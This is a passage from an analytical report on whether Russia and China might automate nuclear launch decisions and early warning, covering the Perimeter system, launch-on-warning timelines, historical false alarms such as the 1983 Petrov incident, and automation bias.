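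Another was to add more places that could send an order. The Soviet Union planned command posts in aircraft and on trains for use in a crisis, a hardened station near Moscow where leaders could shelter, and deep reserve posts in the Urals, including the one whose upgrade became public in 2026. Russia also planned backup communications. Sergei Karakayev, as head of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said in an interview reported in DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces upgrade command and control systems* that each new automated control system would have three redundant communication links. He was using "automated" to describe how orders are transmitted, not who gives them.

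Predelegation is also already part of the procedure. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and for a working link to the leadership. If it found an explosion but no working link, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, but a launch still required him to act.

Given these arrangements, an automatic mode would matter only if a command post's equipment survived but its crew could not or would not send the order. An attack that killed the crew of a bunker deep inside a mountain might well destroy their equipment too, so refusal is the more serious case. Soviet planners had reason to consider it, since most of the missile divisions that received the mistaken preliminary command in Yarynich's story had declined to follow it.

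Leaders can hesitate too. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a 1972 command exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev was asked to push a button after a briefing on a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A planner might conclude that a leader needs a machine to act for him, but it seems at least as likely that a leader this shaken would never agree to switch one on.

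Another way to defeat a decapitation strike is to fire before it lands. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy missiles. Khromov denied that the Soviet Union ever relied on launching on warning. If Russia relies on it now, its leaders would need an automatic mode less, but they would depend much more on the warning system's accuracy.

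The reply is fairly convincing for the threat that Perimeter was built to meet. It is less convincing for the threat that Russian officers describe today, but that threat doesn't make a good case for an automatic mode either, at least of the kind in the published accounts. The officers mainly fear a conventional strike, and Perimeter is designed to fire only after nuclear explosions. If American conventional missiles killed the leadership and cut its communications, the fourth condition would not be met and Perimeter would not fire. To cover this case, Russia would have to let it fire without evidence of a nuclear attack, and a large accident or an ordinary air raid might then be enough to set it off.

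Russia has been able to address the conventional threat more simply, by warning that it might use nuclear weapons first. The military doctrine in force when Podvig's book appeared already allowed a first strike in response to an attack on key parts of the early-warning or command system. This threat costs much less than a new machine and leaves the decision with the president. But it helps only if he is alive to carry it out or if the Americans believe it beforehand, so some of the fear would remain.

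### What Russian officers and scholars say about human control

In 2021 a group of experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote that AI should "definitely" support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, as a tool for analysing the political and military situation, but that the relevant officials should make the final decision. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes the statement and finds an apparent consensus in Russian military and political circles that people should keep full control. The debate in Russia is over automating parts of early warning and of the command system. Another text, quoted in the European Leadership Network's survey, describes how people were involved at that stage after radars and command posts had registered a missile launch. Personnel analysed the missile's flight and made the final judgement on whether the launch was valid.

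These statements fit the restraint view, and there is no particular reason to doubt their sincerity, but they are less precise than they look. A president who issued the preliminary command during a crisis, with the automatic mode on, could truthfully say that he had made the final decision. The wording about "relevant officials" also leaves open whether anyone would have to act after the missiles had landed.

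In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council around 2019, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote that Perimeter could in theory issue launch orders autonomously, but that a human always remains part of the decision chain. He added that fully automatic retaliation was technologically feasible, and that handing authority to machines in advance might return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly. This comes close to conceding the pressure argument, since it makes human control depend on how threatened Russia feels. Relations between Russia and the West have worsened considerably since he wrote the article.

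The same article contains a version of the warning-stage view. Stefanovich found it much more threatening that officers might remain formally in charge but come to base their judgements solely on a machine's conclusions.

In 2016 Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, told students in Tomsk that he feared people would let a machine decide whether to retaliate, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016). He said NATO was not the problem. He thought Russia was secure for the time being but expected hypersonic warheads to change that. Rogozin was fond of striking phrases and was not announcing a policy, but he thought the pressure to automate retaliation was real, and he disliked the prospect.

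Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public pledge to keep human control over nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. Stefanovich (2025) offers an explanation in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*. He accuses Washington of trying to impose its own idea of "meaningful human control" on an extremely sensitive area, and finds this rather cynical while the American military is itself bringing AI into nuclear command. A government that thought this way might refuse to make such a pledge even if it had no plans to automate its nuclear forces. Stefanovich does favour more openness about how decision-support systems work in early warning, and suggests that states could declare unilaterally what they will never do.

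### A second motive: coercion

Fear of decapitation is a defensive motive, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that the original Dead Hand was defensive. But they worry that Russia might use an automatic system to get its way in a war it had started, because other governments might find a programmed threat easier to believe.

The survey experiment behind this argument uses a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin announces that he will use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning system detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order,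 and in the second they have also confirmed that the system is switched on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should still join a NATO attack.

The table gives the effect of the automatic threat compared with the ordinary one.

| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of accidental use |
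|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 British citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. Support for defying Putin stayed between 42 and 47 per cent, so the automatic threat frightened some people without greatly reducing overall support. Respondents in the second sample read milder wording, which no longer said that a computer would make the final decision.

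Puzzlingly, the members of parliament thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat but were less willing to defy the automatic one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They might also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The study's design may also have contributed. Because the sample was small, each member of parliament read both versions and may have responded to the contrast between them, while members of the public read only one. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting designs of this kind, and they randomised the order. They also acknowledge that the lack of any effect on credibility makes the incentive to automate look somewhat limited.

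The experiment measures how the targets of a threat respond, not what Moscow plans, and a Russian leader who wanted to make such a threat would need a different system from the one Podvig describes. That system fires after nuclear explosions on Russian soil, whereas the one in the experiment fires when NATO aircraft deploy. The existing system also will not transmit a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, and in a first strike there would be no attack to produce one. Staff at the central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister, which keeps the leader from starting a nuclear war alone. A coercive system would have to bypass this safeguard, which rather weakens the suggestion that Russia could simply adapt Perimeter for coercion.

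An automatic threat would also fit poorly with Russian doctrine. Zatsepina notes that the 2024 statement of Russia's nuclear deterrence policy stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. A machine with a published trigger would remove some of that uncertainty. Schwartz and Horowitz think a government could avoid this problem by hinting that it had such a system and refusing to say whether it was on. Moscow could do that without building one. The experiment did not test whether such a bluff would work, because every participant read that Western intelligence had confirmed the order.

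## Does short warning time push either country to automate, and at which stage?

The pressure view holds that lack of time, as well as fear of losing the leadership, pushes a country to automate. A leader with only a few minutes to react might want a machine to react for him. The strength of this motive depends on how much time he has and whether he needs to act within it.

### How many minutes are there?

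A leader is short of time only if he wants to fire before the attack lands. His time to decide is then the incoming missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect it, assess the warning, contact the right people, and send and carry out the order.

An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour. American submarines can get much closer to Russia, so their missiles could arrive in about 15 minutes or less, according to *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006). Russia also detects missiles late because its radars are close to the targets they protect. Podvig estimated that Russia might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even ten. The longer figures fit a long-range missile, since a missile fired from a nearby submarine might not be in the air that long. The United States would usually have confirmation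 20 to 25 minutes before impact.

China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Large radars, which detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, could then confirm the alert. The department doesn't give their exact range, but an intercontinental missile travels about 7 kilometres a second, so a radar near the target with a range of 4,000 kilometres would first detect it about ten minutes before impact.

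Neither China nor Russia publishes how long the other steps take, so the times used here are assumptions: three minutes for assessment, two for consultation, and three for sending the order and launching.

| Minutes | Long-range missile at Russia, both sensors | Submarine missile at Russia, both sensors | Long-range missile at China, satellites only | Long-range missile at China, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
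| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Detection and confirmation | −14 | −5 | −4 | −20 |
| Assessment (assumed) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Consultation (assumed) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Transmission and launch (assumed) | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Left for the decision** | **8** | **2** | **18** | **2** |

A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would leave China about three minutes, even if its leaders acted on satellite data alone and the satellites spotted the missile as quickly as they would spot a long-range one.

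The assumed times are probably optimistic. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American command centres display Soviet missiles that did not exist. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig's website, reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the command had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute after that, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which received data from every warning sensor, reported that none had detected anything. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer did not convene even the lowest level of emergency conference until 2.39, and he raised it to the next level at 2.49. If a missile with a 15-minute flight had been on its way, the first conference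 would have begun about a minute before impact. The response to a real attack might have been faster, because the sensors would have agreed with the display.

Software could speed up assessment and transmission, but those steps take only six minutes in this timeline. When both sensors must confirm a long-range missile, most of the delay comes from waiting for the radar, and software can't make the radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. A government that wants much more time can drop the radar check or give up on firing before impact. China may be moving towards dropping the radar check. According to Podvig, Moscow gave up on firing before impact about fifty years ago.

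Automating the decision itself would save only two minutes against the submarine missile. But if the other steps ran a few minutes over, a person would have no time to decide, and only an automatic system could fire before impact. The argument that Lowther and McGiffin made for the United States is strongest in this case, provided that the government insists on firing before it has confirmation.

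### China's move towards launch on warning

The Pentagon uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for a Chinese capability similar to launch on warning. The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024 and will probably go on refining it and training for it for the rest of the decade. It cites several pieces of evidence:

- In 2024 and early 2025 China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors for spotting missile launches.
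- It has several large radars that could probably confirm what the satellites report.
- In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.
- It has probably loaded more than 100 silos, spread over three new fields, with solid-fuel missiles that it can launch quickly.

This is good evidence that China wants the option to launch on warning, though some of it is stronger than the rest. Silos are easy to find and target, so they make most sense if their missiles launch before an attack arrives. But the three fields contain hundreds of silos, and an attacker who did not know which ones held missiles would have to aim at all of them. The December launches show that crews can fire quickly, but a force that had survived a first attack might also need to do that before a second one. The satellites are harder to explain without launch on warning,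 although an early alert would also give leaders time to take shelter and mobile launchers time to disperse.

The size of China's arsenal is weaker evidence of pressure to automate. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. A larger force could support launch on warning, but more weapons would also survive an attack, which makes it easier to wait.

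Analysts can only infer how China would use the capability. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably adopting launch on warning but finds it uncertain how much verification China will require and how much authority it will delegate. Logan and Saunders judged that China had the forces for launch on warning but did not appear to have adopted it. These assessments differ less than they seem to, because a military can build and practise an option for years before its leaders rely on it. No public source shows whether Chinese crews stand ready to fire on warning in peacetime.

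China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first gives its leaders a reason to insist on verifying any warning of an attack, because launching on a false one would break the promise and start a nuclear war. Cheng finds that China still appears to follow the policy in its doctrine and operations, though she thinks its leaders would probably consider abandoning it under an existential threat.

The most specific worry about automation in China concerns how satellite warnings are checked against radar. Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom argue in the Jamestown Foundation analysis that China probably has no firm rule requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They cite Chinese military research on merging data from several sensors into a single result, including a study by researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang. Merging can filter out noise and keep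 the system working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the merged result may not be able to tell whether both sensors detected a missile or the software reported an attack based on only one.

Richter and Tom infer that China lacks a rule for handling false alarms largely because Chinese journals discuss technical fixes much more than such rules. But a rule would probably be secret, and they accept that they cannot be highly confident. They would reconsider if they found that Chinese software assessed each sensor separately, that merged verdicts were only advisory, or that leaders were talking more about false alarms. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, so their argument supports the warning-stage view much more than the pressure view.

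China could also relieve the time pressure by relying more on submarines, which would survive a strike on the silos. On 6 July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues think it was probably a JL-2. A JL-2 fired from waters near China cannot reach the continental United States, but the Pentagon believes China has already replaced it on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. A leader who trusted the submarines to survive and to receive his orders would have much less need to launch the silo missiles quickly.

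### Does Russia launch on warning?

Many people assume that Moscow would fire on warning because the United States has that option, and the country's own documents give this some support. Russia's 2020 statement of nuclear deterrence policy allowed nuclear use on receipt of reliable data about a ballistic missile attack. The 2024 version added reliable data about a massive launch of other air and space weapons as a trigger. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) accepts that this wording allows a launch based on warning data alone. He also notes that the document does not explicitly require the incoming attack to be nuclear.

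He nevertheless argues that ride-out has been the main mode since the early 1970s. In the late 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers fought over strategy in what became known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and then retaliate. Planners rejected launch on warning because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and because Soviet radars would have given the leadership too little time. They also did not need many launchers to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

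In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to add a faster option, firing while the attack was still under way but after the first warheads had exploded. This required missiles that could launch amid nuclear explosions. Engineers hardened the R-36M2 from its electronics to its body and gave it a dark coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov, the former Soviet official whose notes Podvig published, said the programme cost as much as building hardened silos had in the early 1970s. The Soviet term for this option was *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which writers often use to mean launch on warning. That is apparently a mistake, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, so some of the disagreement about Russia may stem from a mistranslation.

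Podvig makes a better case about the Soviet Union than about Russia today. He thinks the main reasons for riding out an attack still apply, and geography certainly does, since new satellites and radars do not change Russia's distance from American submarines. But American missiles are much more accurate than they were in the 1970s, so one of the original reasons no longer holds. His judgement has also shifted. In 2006 he wrote that Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime but seemed to have the option in a crisis, and that this was "most certainly the primary mission" of its warning system. Leaders would also be most likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis.

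The 2024 policy doesn't settle whether Russia mainly plans to launch on warning or to ride out an attack first. Moscow may have chosen the wording to keep an attacker guessing, and a published right to launch on warning does not show that crews train to do it. If ride-out remains the main plan, the time-pressure argument is much weaker for Russia, because a government that intends to wait for explosions does not need to decide within two minutes.

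### When a backup system buys time

Perimeter, the backup system that can pass on a launch order after the leadership is gone, can reduce the pressure on Moscow to launch quickly, though it is often taken as proof of how short of time Moscow feels. A leader who is sure that his forces will retaliate without him does not have to fire at once for fear of losing the chance. He can issue the preliminary command and wait for proof of an attack.

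On this reasoning, automation late in the chain reduces the need to rush at the start. That works only under certain conditions, and a serious crisis could undermine several of them.

A backup system relieves the pressure of short warning only if the leader believes it will work. If he thinks an attack could destroy the reserve command posts, or that a conventional strike could kill him without setting off the sensors, he again has only minutes to decide. He also has to believe that the surviving warheads would be enough. Retaliation against eighty targets might be enough if every warhead got through, but Russian planners worry that American missile defences would stop a weakened retaliation. That gives them a reason to launch the silo missiles before they lose them.

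Leaders can risk issuing the preliminary command on doubtful evidence because a person still has to send the launch order. An automatic mode would also undermine the reasoning by removing this safeguard. A leader who issued the command as a precaution would then rely on the sensors and communication links to distinguish a real attack from an accident.

Finally, the other side has to understand what it is seeing. Washington might detect Russian forces moving to higher readiness and conclude that Moscow was about to strike. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its procedures to the United States, and he doubts that an explanation would have helped. When Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the Americans were sceptical.

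### The case for worrying about warning instead

Whether a state fires before or after impact, somebody has to judge whether the warning is real. Podvig worries most about this stage, in the United States as well as Russia, and he thinks people who respond automatically can create the same problem there as a machine can.

The 1980 alarms are his best evidence. Officers at the American command centres had one kind of display for data directly from some of the sensors and another for NORAD's analysis of all of them. The sensors showed no attack, but the officers still gave a lot of weight to the random numbers on the NORAD display. The fault returned on 6 June, after engineers had put the computers back into the earlier configuration and tried to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and did not call off its alert until 13 minutes after the emergency conference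 had ended.

Podvig blames the procedures more than the officers. The people who wrote the procedures assumed that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and the checklists had no entry for a machine that produced nonsensical data. He thinks AI could make such a mistake harder to catch. Officers can fairly easily distrust a counter that jumps from two missiles to 200. A detailed picture of an attack from a program with a good record would be more convincing, and phoning NORAD would not help if nobody there knew how the program had produced it.

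But NORAD gave the right answer within about three minutes, and the aircraft crews could switch off their engines. A Senate report on the alarms did not consider the order to start the engines unreasonable. The episode is good evidence that people can follow a faulty machine for longer than they should, but it only weakly supports the claim that they would launch weapons because of it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, looked beyond the warning system. He thought the danger of letting AI launch weapons was well understood and relatively easy to rule out, and he worried more about false confidence. Software that analyses satellite images or summarises intelligence for ordinary military purposes could make an error that passes from one system to the next until it reaches a president, who might not know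 that AI had played any part. Stress and lack of time would make automation bias worse. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered this indirect route all but certain.

Other specialists are less worried about early warning. Participants at a February 2025 workshop, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), said AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. They were counting older, rule-based programs that combine data from several sources, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Shanahan. They put early warning among the low-stakes uses and were more concerned about planning, targeting and advice to leaders. Podvig would presumably reply that a simple program can do as much damage as an advanced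 one if everyone believes it, just as a faulty 47-cent chip could cause the false alarm of 1980.

Analysts could test these intuitions by estimating how often every safeguard would fail at once. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose doing this with a method used for nuclear power stations. An analyst starts with an error, such as a program falsely reporting an incoming missile, and traces what could happen next. Other systems might correct the error automatically. If they don't, operators might catch it by checking the original data. If the operators miss it too, the error could become the basis for advice to strike.

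A hypothetical example shows how much automation bias can matter. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, automatic checks miss one in 100 of these, and operators miss one in 100 of the false alarms that the checks let through. A false alarm then gets past both about once in 10,000 years. If the same operators accept whatever the automatic checks have passed, one gets through about once in 100 years.

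Saltini and Pan suggest that governments could agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year. Soviet designers similarly wanted to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Setting such a target is much easier than showing that a system meets it, and Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to measure the risk with confidence.

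### Soviet officers who doubted the machine

The Soviet record, unlike the American one, often shows operators performing well. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically generated a mistaken order that apparently went to all of the Strategic Rocket Forces' roughly thirty command centres, but only one missile division followed it.

Retellings of this story somewhat exaggerate the danger. They usually describe the mistaken order as a "preliminary command", the term Yarynich used in his book and Podvig himself used in September 2026. But Podvig explains in a footnote to his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term differently. The order told units to go on alert, as they would in a crisis, but did not connect the system so that it could carry a launch order. The officers therefore showed good judgement about a less dangerous command, and nobody knows whether they would have doubted one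 that did connect the system.

A more alarming error happened on 13 January 1978, during a senior Party official's visit to a radar site in the Soviet Far East. The unit's commander wanted to demonstrate the system, so he ran a training program that simulated a missile attack from China. He had not told his superiors, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody had started the retaliation procedure.

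In the best-known case, Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellites had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The computer reported one American missile and then several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's pictures did not show a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

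In the popular version, told in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov paused despite protocol and may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. In Russia, PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) is more sceptical of the story, which has been popular in Western media since 1993. Podvig believes Petrov's account and admires what he did, but doubts that the world's fate depended on it. He explains in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and that there were at least three levels above Petrov's centre. He is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. Even if they had all believed the alarm, they could only have issued the preliminary command, and no missile would have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

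That last point depends on Podvig's view that the Soviet Union did not launch on warning. If he is right, the main safeguard in 1983 was the decision to wait for explosions, and Petrov was an additional safeguard. A country that stops waiting loses the main safeguard and depends far more on officers like Petrov to recognize false alarms. This would apply to Russia if it adopted launch on warning, which its 2024 policy allows, and to China if it completes its move to early warning counterstrike.

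Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are also relevant to automation. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new. The first two reasons came from his understanding of politics and strategy, which the satellite software did not have. The others came from experience with unreliable machines.

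### Would better machines be safer?

AI could remove some of the faults that caused these alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reject false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect that a sensor was behaving oddly. That last kind of program might have caught the bad chip in 1980. Agahi also warns against relying too heavily on such tools, because a program may correctly detect a launch without being able to determine whether it is a threat.

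Podvig's reply, which long predates the current wave of AI, is that a more reliable system can be more dangerous overall, because the risk depends both on how often false alarms occur and on how likely people are to believe them. If an upgrade cut false alarms to a fifth but made operators ten times as likely to trust one, the risk would double. In 2006 Podvig thought the American system's better reputation might make it more likely than the Russian one to trigger a mistaken launch. He advised against a Western effort to repair Russia's warning network, partly because Russian officers would trust the repaired network more than it deserved.

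This is plausible, and the Soviet cases fit it, but nobody has measured how trust changes as warning systems improve. A large enough drop in false alarms would outweigh the extra trust. Russia has invested heavily in its network since he wrote, so any protection from the network's poor reputation has probably weakened. China's system is newer still. Its officers could distrust it, as Petrov did his, or they could trust it because they have not yet seen it fail badly.

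Faster assessment may not give leaders more time to think. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that AI meant to lengthen the time for a decision could shorten it instead, by encouraging everyone to move faster. If software saved three minutes, for example, a planner could give the president that extra time or demand a quicker launch.

Podvig argued in 2006 that a government that doubts its warning systems should instead take them out of the launch decision altogether. Only a state confident of surviving a first strike can do that, and China is spending heavily on satellites and radars that would let it launch before such a strike lands.

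## Does technical weakness hold automation back or encourage it?

Kania found that weaknesses in China's early warning appeared to be driving some of the Chinese military's interest in AI. Other analysts expect technical weakness to limit automation, reasoning that a government with poor sensors, chips or software cannot automate its nuclear forces or would worry too much about errors to try. The opposite inference is that such a government has the most to gain from automation, because machines could make up for late warning and for forces that might not survive an attack.

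Analysts who think weakness encourages automation and those who think it holds automation back often have different weaknesses in mind, and a country can have one without the other. A vulnerable nuclear force gives a government a motive to automate, while poor technology makes an automated system harder to build and more likely to fail.

### Why an insecure state might take the risk

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argued that states are more likely to automate their nuclear forces when they doubt their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that trusts this capability expects to be able to retaliate even if it misses a warning, so it has little reason to accept a higher risk of accidents in return for a faster response. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons or its command system in an attack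 has much more to fear from a missed warning. It might therefore automate early warning, let machines choose some targets, put nuclear weapons on long-endurance drones or adopt a more automated launch procedure.

Suppose an automatic system would raise a secure state's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 95 to 99 per cent, and an insecure state's from 40 to 80 per cent. The insecure state gains ten times as much, so it would have a much better reason to build a system if both states' systems were equally likely to launch by accident. But if poor sensors and software made its system ten times as likely to launch by accident, the extra risk would cancel out the extra gain.

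In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) has since restated the argument more cautiously. He still expects states with less confidence in their second strike to take more risks with AI, but says there is too little evidence to test this. He also stresses that militaries want their systems to work. In theory, a military that feared decapitation might fully automate its early warning, but he thinks this is less likely in practice because militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail.

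The argument also fits some countries better than others. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might find automation tempting, and both have much smaller arsenals than Russia or China. But he thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could follow from its conventional inferiority to the United States. Such weapons might survive longer or reach their targets more reliably, but a person could still order their use.

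The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it feared a decapitation strike, which fits the argument. But in 1985, after years of such fear, Belyakov complained that fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. The United States, which the 2019 paper treats as a secure state, also automated, so insecurity can't be the only reason states do so. In 1968 it introduced a network that could keep transmitting a launch message once a person had started it, even if an attack then destroyed the command centres.

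Insecure states also have options other than automation. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that Chinese scholars worried about American AI have suggested hardening missile silos and deceiving enemy sensors. China is also building more missiles and submarines. If these make its leaders feel secure, the 2019 argument implies that they will become less willing to take risks with automation. Someone who thinks poor technology holds China back should expect them to become more willing, since China's technology is improving at the same time.

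### A fixed rule needs much less than AI

Much of the disagreement comes from what analysts mean by "automation". In 2019, Horowitz and his colleagues mostly used the word for rule-based systems. They thought systems that learn from data were too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt such systems late. Their paper is so a poor basis for predicting that an insecure state will hand its launch decision to modern AI.

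A system that sends a launch order under set conditions needs sensors, working communications and fairly simple electronics. Soviet engineers had all of these in the 1980s. A shortage of advanced chips or a lack of good language models would not stop Russia from building such a system. AI that combines sensor data or advises a leader is much more demanding.

| Job | What it needs | Real data for building and testing it |
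|---|---|---|
| Sending a launch order when fixed conditions hold | Sensors, communication links and simple electronics | Nuclear tests and communication drills |
| Recognising missiles in flight | Satellites, radars and software that combines their data | Missile tests and space launches, but no mass attack |
| Predicting an attack that has not begun | Intelligence from many sources | None |
| Advising a leader in a nuclear crisis | Language software and secure computers | Exercises and a few past crises |

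Simple rules can still fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their fuel and communication systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Horowitz and colleagues use the case to show that even rigorous testing does not remove every error. A nuclear system would be harder to test than a fighter, because nobody can fully rehearse the conditions of a nuclear war.

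### The shortage of training data

A learning system needs examples, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Horowitz expects militaries would have to train early-warning AI on simulated data, which raises the risk of a flaw. A simulation contains only the attacks its designers thought of, and they could not check it against a real attack.

The shortage is worse for some tasks than for others. China and Russia have real recordings of single rockets from many missile tests and space launches, but none of hundreds of missiles arriving while an enemy jams the radars and attacks the satellites. A program could therefore perform very well on everyday launches without anyone knowing how well it would work in a war.

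Predicting an attack before it starts is even harder. Horowitz and colleagues wrote that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. A country preparing to strike first might also look much like one that fears a strike and is preparing to retaliate. Some programs can learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual without having seen an attack, but they can't determine why it is unusual.

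Designers can reduce the problem by having warning systems report what their sensors measure instead of interpreting it. In 1983 Petrov's equipment displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system reporting "flash" would have made its evidence clearer and reduced the risk of automation bias. The operator would then need time to interpret the flash.

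Lack of data makes nuclear AI less reliable, but governments may use it anyway. The Soviet Union relied on VRYAN, its first-strike warning program, even though the program's data was slanted. Horowitz and colleagues add that many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to trust a program's numbers. The case is evidence against the idea that governments will wait for good data, although VRYAN only advised Soviet leaders and did not control any weapons.

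### Russia's AI is strongest on the battlefield

Sanctions and weak institutions have shaped Russian military AI without stopping it. For years the Defence Ministry tried to build one automated command system linking sensors, commanders and weapons at every level. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the war in Ukraine has shifted the effort to smaller programs for specific battlefield tasks.

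One of these, Glaz/Groza, connects drone crews with artillery. A drone operator marks a target on the video, and the software extracts its coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop. A second program calculates how the guns should fire. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and the program corrects the aim. The system has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

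The Russian military rates its technology for analysing images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use, but rates its language technology at only 1 to 3. Part of the reason is that the war constantly supplies data for training image analysis. A senior Russian drone officer says his country's forces strike roughly 300 targets a day, and since 2025 the military has been collecting drone footage and strike results to train AI. Engineers can use this data to train AI to find tanks, but the war provides no examples for training it to recognise a nuclear attack.

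Sanctions matter less than they might because Russian developers can download foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. They run models such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen on their own computers. But software from outside sources can be compromised. In early 2025 spyware in a copy of AlpineQuest, a civilian mapping app that Russian troops used, stole location data and files from their devices. A nuclear command would presumably be much more careful about what it installed.

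CSIS blames the failure of the larger command system mainly on organisation. The ministry depends on Soviet-era research institutes that are good at missiles and electronic warfare but slow at modern software, and that still gather requirements partly through paper questionnaires. This may hold back AI that advises Russia's leaders, but it is much weaker evidence that Russia would struggle to build an automatic launch mode, because that relies on the kind of hardware these institutes know how to build.

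### What limits China

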